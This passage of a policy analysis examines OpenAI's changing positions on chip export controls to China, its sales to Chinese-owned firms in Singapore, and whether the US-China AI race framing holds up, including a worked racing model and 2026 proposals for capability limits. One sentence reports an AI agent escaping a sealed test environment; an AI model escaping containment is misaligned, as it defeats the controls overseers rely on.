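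A partner can prepare by keeping its own copies of its data, regularly testing a second model and making sure officials can still do the work without AI. The second model could be open-weight, so that no supplier could switch it off. Amrani asks why the Emirates don't use the language models they developed themselves. These are less advanced but would probably be good enough to check food import forms. The promise to avoid Chinese AI might complicate using a Chinese model, though a government that Washington had cut off would have little reason to keep that promise.

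OpenAI and its government partners depend on each other. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If they do, suspending work in Abu Dhabi over a breach of its principles would become much more expensive for OpenAI. A small democracy like Estonia has no such financial leverage over the company.

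## Has OpenAI kept to its position on chip sales to China?

In its policy papers, OpenAI has never asked Washington to allow more AI chip sales to China, but the company hasn't consistently argued for limits either. It supported strict controls in March 2025, then said less and less about them. By October 2026 it was silent on them in Congress, just as lawmakers were trying to pass such controls into law. It supported them again in November. The timing suggests that OpenAI was following the politics in Washington more than a settled view about chips. It was also selling its own AI to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore.

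### What OpenAI said about chips for China

| Date | Occasion | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Keep strict controls and consider widening them |
| May 2025 | Altman's Senate testimony | Some limits are necessary, but the aim should be to spread American AI |
| August 2025 | Altman's remarks to reporters | Doubts that limiting chips will work |
| October 2025 | Letter to the White House | No request about chips for China |
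| June 2026 | Blueprint for a federal framework | "Strengthen export controls", without naming China |
| October 2026 | Politico's report on lobbying in Congress | Silence on the chip bills |
| November 2026 | Bloomberg's report on the same effort | Support for limiting China's access |

In March 2025, Lehane wanted to keep the existing controls on advanced chips, which then covered the H200, and suggested extending them to chips for large-scale inference. That description fits Nvidia's H20. If the government had followed OpenAI's advice, China would have got neither of the chips that President Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell.

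Altman was less definite when he testified to the Senate that May. When senators asked about the diffusion rule, which the administration had just decided to drop, he welcomed the decision. He said that some constraints would still be necessary, but that the United States should think about winning diffusion instead of stopping it. This matches Lehane's submission, but it concerns the countries in the middle tier and is little evidence of OpenAI's position on China.

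The first real doubt came in August 2025, a month after the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales, when Altman told reporters his instinct was that limiting the number of chips reaching China wouldn't work. He said a government might control the wrong thing, and China could build its own chip factories or find some other way around the controls. He didn't ask for the controls to end, and may still have preferred them to the alternative, but his remarks were much less confident than the March submission.

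In the October 2025 letter, Lehane raised export rules only in connection with safety testing. To check whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, a company may have to share sensitive technical information with its testers. If a tester is a foreign citizen, American law can treat this as an export even when it happens in the United States. Lehane wanted the government either to give vetted staff a general authorisation for such work or to confirm that it needs no licence.

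*OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) lists this request among the signs that OpenAI had softened, but the request is poor evidence of that because it has nothing to do with chips. Lehane's silence on chip sales is stronger evidence. None of the eleven proposals in the letter's national security section deals with selling chips to China, though one covers accessibility rules for government software. This evidence is limited, however, because most of the letter is about electricity and Trump did not approve H200 sales until six weeks later.

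By the time of the June 2026 blueprint, those sales were official policy, and a call to "strengthen export controls" could have meant, for example, reversing the H200 decision or only stopping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. OpenAI made the request in part of one sentence of the nine-page document. It asked policymakers to "close known loopholes" but did not identify any, and it did not name China or a bill.

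OpenAI's stated reason had also changed. In 2025 Lehane had presented controls mainly as a way to win a competition. The blueprint calls American leadership in compute "a frontier safety strategy", because it would let the government evaluate and govern the most capable systems. That reason applies even for people who care little about who sells the most AI. It also makes the vagueness harder to understand, since a company that considered chip controls necessary for safety would presumably want lawmakers to know which ones.

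OpenAI had also become more open to dealing with Beijing. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane said in May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping, that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. This is compatible with strict chip controls. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while restricting the technology the Soviets could buy.

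### The bills in Congress

Until recently, the executive branch and Congress mostly agreed about chip sales to China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes a years-long bipartisan consensus that the Trump administration upended. Members of both parties responded by trying to write limits on the sales into law, so that a president could not remove them with a new licensing policy.

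Their main bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the think tank FDD, explains that the bill borrows a procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would have to send Congress its proposed licences for advanced chips. Congress would then have 30 days to block a licence by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval.

This power is limited because a president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed them, and the sales went ahead. Under the review, officials would still have to defend a sale in public before it happened, which might discourage some of them from approving it.

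Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 30 April 2026. According to FDD Action, the bill would also prohibit exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and speed up trusted American companies' exports to allies. The prohibition matters more than the review because it would apply without a further vote.

Two other bills usually travel with it. All three resemble something that OpenAI had asked for or suggested in March 2025:

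| Bill | What it would do | OpenAI's related idea, March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban the most capable chips for adversaries, let Congress review licences, speed up sales to allies | Keep controls on advanced chips for China and let allies buy without caps |
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location | "Hardware-enabled mechanisms" in countries with a record of diversion |
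| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment | Possible new controls on components for making AI chips |

The bills don't exactly match Lehane's proposals, which did not include congressional review of licences and would have required location checks in fewer countries. *Senate NDAA takes major step to strengthen AI chip export controls*, by ARI, an advocacy group that supports the bills, explains that the Chip Security Act is meant to detect smuggling, which OpenAI had also wanted to prevent. If OpenAI still held its March 2025 views, it would have had little reason to stay out of this debate.

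The bills advanced quickly at first. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export control measures. At the time, Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted objections from the White House and industry. In July, senators prepared to put all three bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Tech* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, so supporters of other measures like to attach them to it. A president can block a single provision only by vetoing the whole bill.

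By September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House and the Commerce Department to help remove or soften the provisions, as Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Supporters planned to make their push between the November election and the start of the new Congress, and they expected OpenAI to help.

In early December the defence bill was not yet law, and The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before moving on stricter controls. Congress was close to passing a ban on Blackwell sales. Officials already refuse those sales by default, so the ban would mainly stop Trump from changing his mind, and it wouldn't affect the H200.

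### Silence in October and support in November

Politico, citing congressional aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of OpenAI's position, reported on 20 October 2026 that the company had stopped pushing for strict limits on chip sales to China. According to Stan, one aide recalled that OpenAI had been on the same side but said its position was now "a bit more fuzzy". The aide added that silence was helping Nvidia.

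Politico didn't name these people, and the aide evidently wanted the bills to pass. But aides who work on a bill are well placed to notice when a company stops supporting it. Their account also fits OpenAI's published papers, which contained less about chips for China in June 2026 than in March 2025. None of these sources accused OpenAI of lobbying against the bills. Anthropic, by contrast, supported several of the bills and left a trade group in September because the group wanted to soften them.

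The change confused people inside OpenAI too. Noam Brown, a senior research scientist, posted a link to a news story about the company's changing stance in an internal Slack channel and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?" The company's policy leaders replied in writing, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

By 13 November, OpenAI was backing an effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips, according to *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. This was little more than three weeks after Politico's story and still in time for the fight over the defence bill, although supporters of the controls had spent at least part of the autumn without OpenAI's support.

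The politics had changed considerably in those three weeks. Democrats had won both houses of Congress. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that on 11 November senior lawmakers from both parties were pressing for tighter controls and citing allegations about Jensen Huang. The same day, Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited sources who said Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had stalled them.

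Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also backed limits that week, according to EconoTimes' *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry* (2026). By then, a company could support the controls with much less risk of damaging its relations with the White House.

### Why did OpenAI go quiet?

One explanation is Nvidia's financial support for OpenAI. Stan reports that Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of a data centre in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease and where Nvidia will be the only chip supplier. Such a guarantee makes financing cheaper because lenders can turn to Nvidia if the project goes wrong. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's chief financial officer had suggested that the federal government provide similar backing.

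If Nvidia's money explains the silence, OpenAI should have softened its position as the two companies grew closer and not hardened it again while the deals lasted. The evidence fits the first part of this prediction fairly well. Altman voiced his doubts before any of these deals, but the October 2025 letter came a month after Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

The second half doesn't fit the evidence well. OpenAI asked for stronger controls in its June 2026 blueprint, four months after the $30 billion investment, and supported limits again in November with both deals in place. Anthropic also kept supporting the chip bills after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it, which shows that a company can take Nvidia's money and still oppose it in Congress. The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon and so depends less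 on Nvidia.

Nvidia would also have trouble punishing OpenAI. Its licensed sales to China are small compared with its stake in OpenAI, so it probably has more to lose from OpenAI's failure than from the chip bills. Its influence may be more informal. OpenAI needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the supplier that decides who gets them first, even if Nvidia never makes a threat.

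Deference to Trump explains more of the timing. If OpenAI were deferring to him, it would call for strict controls when the administration favoured them, go quiet when Trump allowed sales, and speak up again once it was safe. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern. It asked for strict controls a month before the administration halted H20 sales, and Altman expressed doubts a month after sales resumed. The company backed limits again within days of the report that Trump had approved new curbs.

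A lobbyist gave Politico the same explanation in October, saying "They got the message" and "There is no appetite to challenge the president at this moment." OpenAI has a practical reason not to challenge him, because it needs the Commerce Department's permission to send chips to its data centres abroad.

This account has two problems. First, OpenAI did differ with the White House over AI safety in 2026, so it was not simply repeating whatever the administration wanted. But Trump had personally approved the H200 sales, and opposing him on chips may have seemed riskier than disagreeing about which agency should test models. Second, if Caputo and Curi's sources are right, Trump may already have favoured new curbs while OpenAI was keeping quiet. OpenAI could have misread him or been more worried about Lutnick.

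Perhaps OpenAI had changed its mind about whether controls work. Altman's remarks in August 2025 suggest it had, and events since then have given some reason to doubt the controls. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to about 8 per cent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's rises to about half. If Chinese companies are replacing Nvidia anyway, American controls may matter less every year.

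But OpenAI asked for stronger controls in June and supported limits in November. A company that no longer believed controls worked would probably have argued against them, or at least proposed something better. The Bernstein forecast doesn't show whether controls work, either. Huawei's share of the market could grow if China has enough good chips, but also if it has too few and Huawei makes most of them.

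The last possibility is that OpenAI was putting most of its effort in Congress into AI safety rules rather than the issue of chip sales. In September it was pressing Congress to make such rules mandatory, as Stanciuc reports. One of its top executives also endorsed a plan to require outside safety reviews of AI companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

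This explanation is weak on its own, since endorsing a bill takes only a letter and a few phone calls, and Anthropic worked on both subjects. It is more convincing when combined with deference to Trump, because a federal safety law would need the president's signature and OpenAI may not have wanted to use up goodwill on chips. In that case its silence was tactical, and its view of China may not have changed.

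The public evidence isn't enough to clearly separate these motives. Aides can see what a company does in their offices, but not what its executives say to each other about Nvidia or Trump. OpenAI's return in November is the most useful clue, because by then Trump's reported position had changed and Nvidia's investment had not. This counts against the idea that Nvidia's investment had kept OpenAI quiet, and somewhat supports political caution as the motive. Embarrassment over Politico's story and questions from OpenAI's own staff could also explain the return.

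### Sales to Chinese companies in Singapore

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* investigation for this. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

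The sales were legal. The 1260H list restricts what the Pentagon may buy, but does not forbid American companies from selling to the firms on it. Chip controls don't cover these sales either, because a customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the chips or the model's weights. The Commerce Department had also approved chip sales to all three parent companies.

The sales are much harder to reconcile with what OpenAI had asked for. In March 2025 Lehane wanted to prohibit China from "accessing democratic AI systems". An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore counts as China by ownership but not by location. OpenAI could say that it was serving a customer in a friendly country, but American chip controls judge a Chinese company's foreign branches by ownership.

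The US government repeated that rule in guidance on 31 May 2026, and two days later OpenAI published its call to close loopholes in export controls. The company was asking for stricter limits on hardware while selling its own product through a similar gap. It could have stopped doing so without a new law. Anthropic had decided in September 2025 to refuse service to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.

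OpenAI has a reasonable case for treating models and chips differently. It can cut off a customer in Singapore the day it discovers abuse or the law changes, whereas a chip in a Chinese data centre will keep working for years. It can also monitor how a known customer uses its models. If a Chinese company's foreign offices come to rely on ChatGPT, that arguably extends the "democratic rails" that Lehane wants the world to build on.

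The risk of distillation weakens the argument. In February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that Chinese developers were using disguised accounts to collect its models' answers and train competing models. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all develop such models, and a subsidiary with a legitimate account could pass answers to its parent for the same purpose, although OpenAI would know whose account it was. There is no public evidence that any of the three did so. But if disguised accounts endanger American AI, being legal is not enough to justify open sales to the same kind of company.

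## Does OpenAI's picture of a race with China hold up?

OpenAI's picture holds up only in part. American and Chinese companies are competing to build better AI, and there are good reasons not to want China's government in the lead. But there is little public evidence that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the first country to build it might not keep its advantage. Racing also gives both sides a reason to neglect safety. By late 2026 OpenAI was itself proposing that AI developers agree to limit what they build, which is hard to combine with staying as far ahead of China as possible.

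### The argument and its premises

OpenAI has described AI as a race that America "can and must win", as Tech.co's *ChatGPT Owner on AI* reported. The full argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will give lasting economic and military power to whoever leads in it.
2. Either the United States and its allies or China will lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse for freedom than an American one.
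4. So the United States must stay ahead, and the government should help its AI companies move faster.

The first premise requires a lead that rivals can't quickly erase. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but that lead did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Catching up has been even easier in AI so far, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average.

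Recursive self-improvement could change this. Suppose two laboratories are seven months apart, and the leader's AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of its research. By the time the second laboratory reaches the same point seven months later, the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in 21 months at the old speed. If the second laboratory then speeds up just as much, the gap stops growing. It keeps growing only if the leader's research continues to accelerate. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days, but that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet. The first premise therefore depends on a process that has only partly begun.

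There is also a historical case against the picture of a race. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained power in past industrial revolutions more by spreading new technology throughout their economies than by inventing it first. That fits Lehane's talk of "winning diffusion" quite well. But such a contest lasts for decades and has no fixed end, so a lead of a few months at the frontier would matter much less.

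The second premise implies that one country leads in AI as a whole. The United States is ahead in chips and the most capable models, while China builds far more power plants, installs more industrial robots and makes most of the popular open-weight models. Each country could easily stay ahead in its own areas.

The third premise is the strongest. China's government censors chatbots and uses AI to watch its citizens, and nobody can vote it out. But which country builds superintelligence matters little unless the people who build it can control it.

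Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion goes too far, because a country can stay ahead without speeding up, by denying chips to its rival or stopping spies from stealing its models.

### What does China's government want?

In the 2017 plan that Altman cited in his 2024 op-ed, China's State Council aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These ambitious goals concern industry and everyday use, and neither document sets a date for building AI that surpasses people.

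China's known state spending also looks small for a sprint. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. The same month, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in Stargate over four years, about 60 times as much. The comparison understates China's effort, because local governments and companies spend a lot too. Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan for cloud computing and AI over three years, though American companies were still spending far more.

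Beijing's decision to hold back H200 chips that Washington had licensed may be better evidence of its priorities than its plans are. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and thought the winner would take everything, would probably have let Chinese laboratories buy every chip they could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about ending its dependence on American suppliers, which is also a way of competing with the United States, but a slower one than OpenAI describes.

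In public, Chinese leaders talk about both development and danger. The Express Tribune's *AI meets geopolitics* describes a governance framework that calls AI an "international public good" and warns of unprecedented risks. Xi Jinping said at the White House on 24 September 2026 that countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Two months earlier, China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

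Beijing gives up little by making such statements. Roytburg notes that they let it present itself as the responsible party, and that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Even a government that sincerely fears losing control of AI could still want to be first.

Some Chinese companies pursue the same goal as OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder has said that he wants to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of superintelligence. So companies are racing to build more capable models, but there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has organised its policy around winning that race.

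### Is the race a dangerous fiction?

Some researchers think that talking about a race is harmful in itself. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both talk of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely.

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese push for superintelligence and decisive power over the United States, and that Americans had largely created the story themselves. It helped opponents of regulation, who could present any rule as helping China. He also feared that the story could become self-fulfilling, because Chinese leaders would have good reason to start racing if American leaders said they were racing for a decisive advantage.

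In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Chinese officials could reasonably read that as a sign that the US intends to pursue such a programme.

People who think the race is real argue that China's plans from 2017 or 2025 are poor evidence of what it will do in 2028. They say the Party can redirect companies and money quickly and might hide a military programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the Chinese government would make an all-out effort once it understood what superintelligence could do. Another argument is that Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones, so a pause in the United States alone could let them take the lead even if Beijing did not intend it.

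The last point seems right to me, though it doesn't show that China is racing in the sense OpenAI needs.

Aschenbrenner's prediction is harder to judge because it is about the future, and any calm statement from Beijing is compatible with it. It is a stronger reason to prepare for a Chinese sprint, for example by protecting model weights, than to act as if the sprint had begun, because acting that way makes a sprint more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument is also limited, because even if Americans did create the story of a race, Chinese companies have now had years of export controls and hostile speeches to react to, and Washington can't undo that by changing how it talks.

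### How racing reduces safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the danger of an AI race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution takes time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its caution, and the fastest team wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a caution of 0.4 has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

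Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.7, a Chinese team has a capability of 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. Each team values its own success at 1, the other team's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

If the American team chooses a caution of 0.6, its speed is 0.1. The Chinese team can beat it with a caution just under 0.4, and winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the Chinese team. Letting the Americans win is worth only 0.3 (a 60 per cent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5), so the Chinese team overtakes.

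If the American team chooses a caution of 0.4 instead, its speed is 0.3, and the Chinese team would have to cut its own caution below 0.2 to win. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to the Chinese team, and letting the Americans win is worth exactly 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. Therefore 0.4 is the most caution the American team can choose without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

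In general, the most caution the leader can exercise is its lead divided by the teams' hostility, capped at 1. Hostility here is 1 minus the value each team puts on the other's success.

| Situation | Lead | Hostility | Leader's caution | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The teams are more hostile | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The leader is further ahead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
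| The leader is somewhat further ahead, but the teams are more hostile | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |

The last row could describe export controls that slow China down but also make it more hostile. The two effects cancel out exactly in this example, but in reality either could be larger.

Both teams do worse by racing. If they could make a binding agreement to be fully cautious, the American team would still win, because it is more capable, and its AI would be safe. The outcome would be worth 1 instead of 0.4 to the American team, and 0.5 instead of 0.2 to the Chinese team, even though the Chinese team is certain to lose the race.

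The model depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that one team wins everything and that only the winner's caution matters. Each unit of caution slows a team by the same amount. The teams choose how cautious to be once, and can't negotiate or watch each other and adjust. In reality, caution sometimes helps a company, because customers avoid products they don't trust, and accidents can be small enough to learn from. The model is therefore useful for the direction of its effects, but the percentages in the table are not forecasts. More hostility makes disaster more likely, and so does a narrower lead.

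### Does a lead leave time for caution?

OpenAI could accept all of this and still argue for staying ahead, because in the model the leader can be more cautious when its lead is longer. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage if it had a lead of a year or two, but not if its lead were only a month or two.

I find this the best argument for an American lead. It holds even if China isn't sprinting, as long as Chinese laboratories keep going while American ones stop to check their work. It supports chip controls better than it supports most of what OpenAI asked for in 2025, since controls lengthen the lead without making American laboratories go faster.

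But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to be careful. OpenAI can point to some evidence that it would. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a sealed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Much of that cost probably came from American competitors. OpenAI's closest competitors include Anthropic and Google, and a seven-month lead over China does not give OpenAI extra time against either of them. The American laboratories could use the national lead for safety only if a rule or agreement bound them all. This counts against one of the main uses of the race argument, since in 2025 Lehane cited China when he asked for lighter regulation of those same companies.

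A lead over open-weight models also protects people only for a while. Hall quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere once similar ones are free to download. If a dangerous ability appears in an American model in January and in a downloadable Chinese one in August, there are seven months to repair software and prepare hospitals, which is useful only if someone does that work.

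### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

OpenAI had considered a slowdown before. In its late 2025 *AI progress and recommendations*, the company thought today's AI should spread everywhere with little extra regulation, but it was open to the idea that the whole field might need to slow down for superintelligence. In May 2026 it backed a global governance body that would include China. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* later called for compatible national safety rules, trusted channels for sharing findings about risks, and coordinated responses to incidents.

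The language became more urgent in September. On the 9th, Lehane called for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that held back capabilities. He also wrote that safety should increasingly set the pace of progress.

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked the US government to lead an international effort on technical standards, including standards for recursive self-improvement. Countries would use common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. According to the passage quoted by Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and national governments would still make the decisions. Yildirim asks whether Beijing would trust Washington to define the standards.

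That is a serious obstacle, although non-binding standards threaten China less than a treaty would. China could adopt a common way of measuring how well a model can hack without accepting American leadership of anything else. But a proposal that begins with American leadership is poorly suited to attracting a government that has just founded its own international AI organisation.

OpenAI's proposal was very well timed, whether deliberately or by luck. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that it followed talks between American and Chinese officials and preceded Altman's speech at the United Nations. The next day Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said she was "cautiously optimistic" about the two countries working together on AI and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously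 optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. As Roytburg points out, this undercuts the industry's usual claim that companies are in a race they can't leave.

In October, a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed technical staff on China's approach, according to a Politico report relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia can't commit the Chinese government to anything, but the question suggests that at least some researchers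 don't think a Chinese sprint is inevitable.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman made the boldest proposal, that AI laboratories should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

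They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

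Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The test is sensible, but companies could easily disagree about whether a model had passed it. Altman and Brockman did not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Is there a third option after all?

Altman wrote in a 2024 op-ed that either democracies or authoritarian states would shape AI, and that "there is no third option". Cooperation with China doesn't strictly contradict this, because two countries can compete over whose AI the world uses and still agree not to let AI design biological weapons. Altman proposed an international agency in the same op-ed.

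Limits on capability are harder to reconcile with an American lead. If both countries respect the same limit, the leader has to stop there until it can show that going further is safe, while the other side keeps approaching. A rival seven months behind would catch up in about seven months if the limit stayed where it was. The agreement would then have ended the American lead in capability, though the United States could still have more chips and more customers.

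OpenAI has to decide why it wants a lead over China. Giving up some of that lead in return for Chinese caution could be an excellent trade if the aim is to gain time for safety, but no Chinese government would have a reason to sign an agreement if the aim is lasting American dominance. The 30 November proposal makes sense only if the aim is safety, while much of OpenAI's language in 2025 suggests that it is dominance.

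Washington has not taken up the larger idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in September that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed it in Geneva in 2024. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Maxwell reports that the United States and nine allies signed a declaration in November on securing the AI supply chain against China.

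A notification system needs little verification, because each side reports its own accidents and the other can ignore reports it doubts. A limit on capability needs much more, because each government would have to know that the other wasn't secretly training a system that exceeded it.

Large training runs are fairly hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H200s for three months, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw nearly 60 megawatts, as much as a small city. Inspectors could count chips, compare a site's electricity use with its declared work and check records of what the chips had run. But a developer could split the work among several sites or find a method that needs less compute. It could also improve a finished model through further training that looks like ordinary use from outside.

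Perplexity would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors would have to test the developer's best model, not a weaker substitute, on text that was not in its training data. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

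Publishing scores could also encourage teams to take more risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams are less cautious when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much caution to drop to catch up. Publishing scores is therefore safer with an enforceable limit than without one.

Export controls complicate any agreement with China to limit AI. Features that report a chip's location could help inspectors, but the US can't require them in Huawei's chips. As China relies more on its own hardware, the US can see less of China's computing and has less to offer in exchange for inspections. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned at the Security Council that safety must not become a way to deny countries technology. Beijing will probably suspect that motive in any limit OpenAI proposes, because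 OpenAI was lobbying that same month to restrict China's chips.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the Security Council that governments take a more gradual route. They would first agree on narrow bans that everyone can accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system. This seems more realistic than starting with a limit on superintelligence, though it may be too slow if AI systems can soon improve themselves.

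Even American companies have found it hard to let each other inspect their models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #82* that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, which any customer could already use. An agreement with China would have to cover models that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

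## What does OpenAI gain, and how do companies with other interests argue?

OpenAI would gain money, customers or chips from nearly everything it has asked Washington for. It could still be right, but its support for a policy is weak evidence that the policy is good for the country. The evidence is better when a company takes a position against its own interests, or when companies with different interests agree. Most of the large AI companies have taken the positions on chips and state law that one would expect from their business interests. OpenAI spends far less on federal lobbying than Meta or Google, though its president has given tens of millions of dollars to political groups.

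### How to judge an interested party

A company's motive for making an argument doesn't determine whether the argument is sound. If a maker of smoke alarms lobbies for a law that requires them, fire statistics are still the way to judge the law. The company's motive matters more when the facts are uncertain and lawmakers have to decide how far to trust its word.

A company's claim is stronger evidence if the company would have been unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a policy would help the country, and the policy would make a company richer. Suppose also that the company would support the policy in 95 per cent of cases where it helps the country and 90 per cent of cases where it doesn't. Learning of the company's support should then raise the lawmaker's estimate only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

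Now suppose the policy would cost the company money, so it would support 40 per cent of helpful policies and 10 per cent of unhelpful ones. Its support should then raise the lawmaker's confidence that the policy is helpful to 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company's support is more informative when a policy would cost it money than when it would profit.

Some costs are misleading, though. A $5 million audit would be negligible for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up, so a large company may welcome a rule that hurts its competitors more. A company can also endorse a bill that it expects to fail.

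Agreement between companies is weak evidence for a policy if they all stand to gain from it. Just Security compared submissions for the AI Action Plan and found that in March 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all urged the government to expand the energy supply and use more AI. All three need electricity and sell AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which does not sell AI, warned that rushing to adopt it could waste tax money on "snake oil" products.

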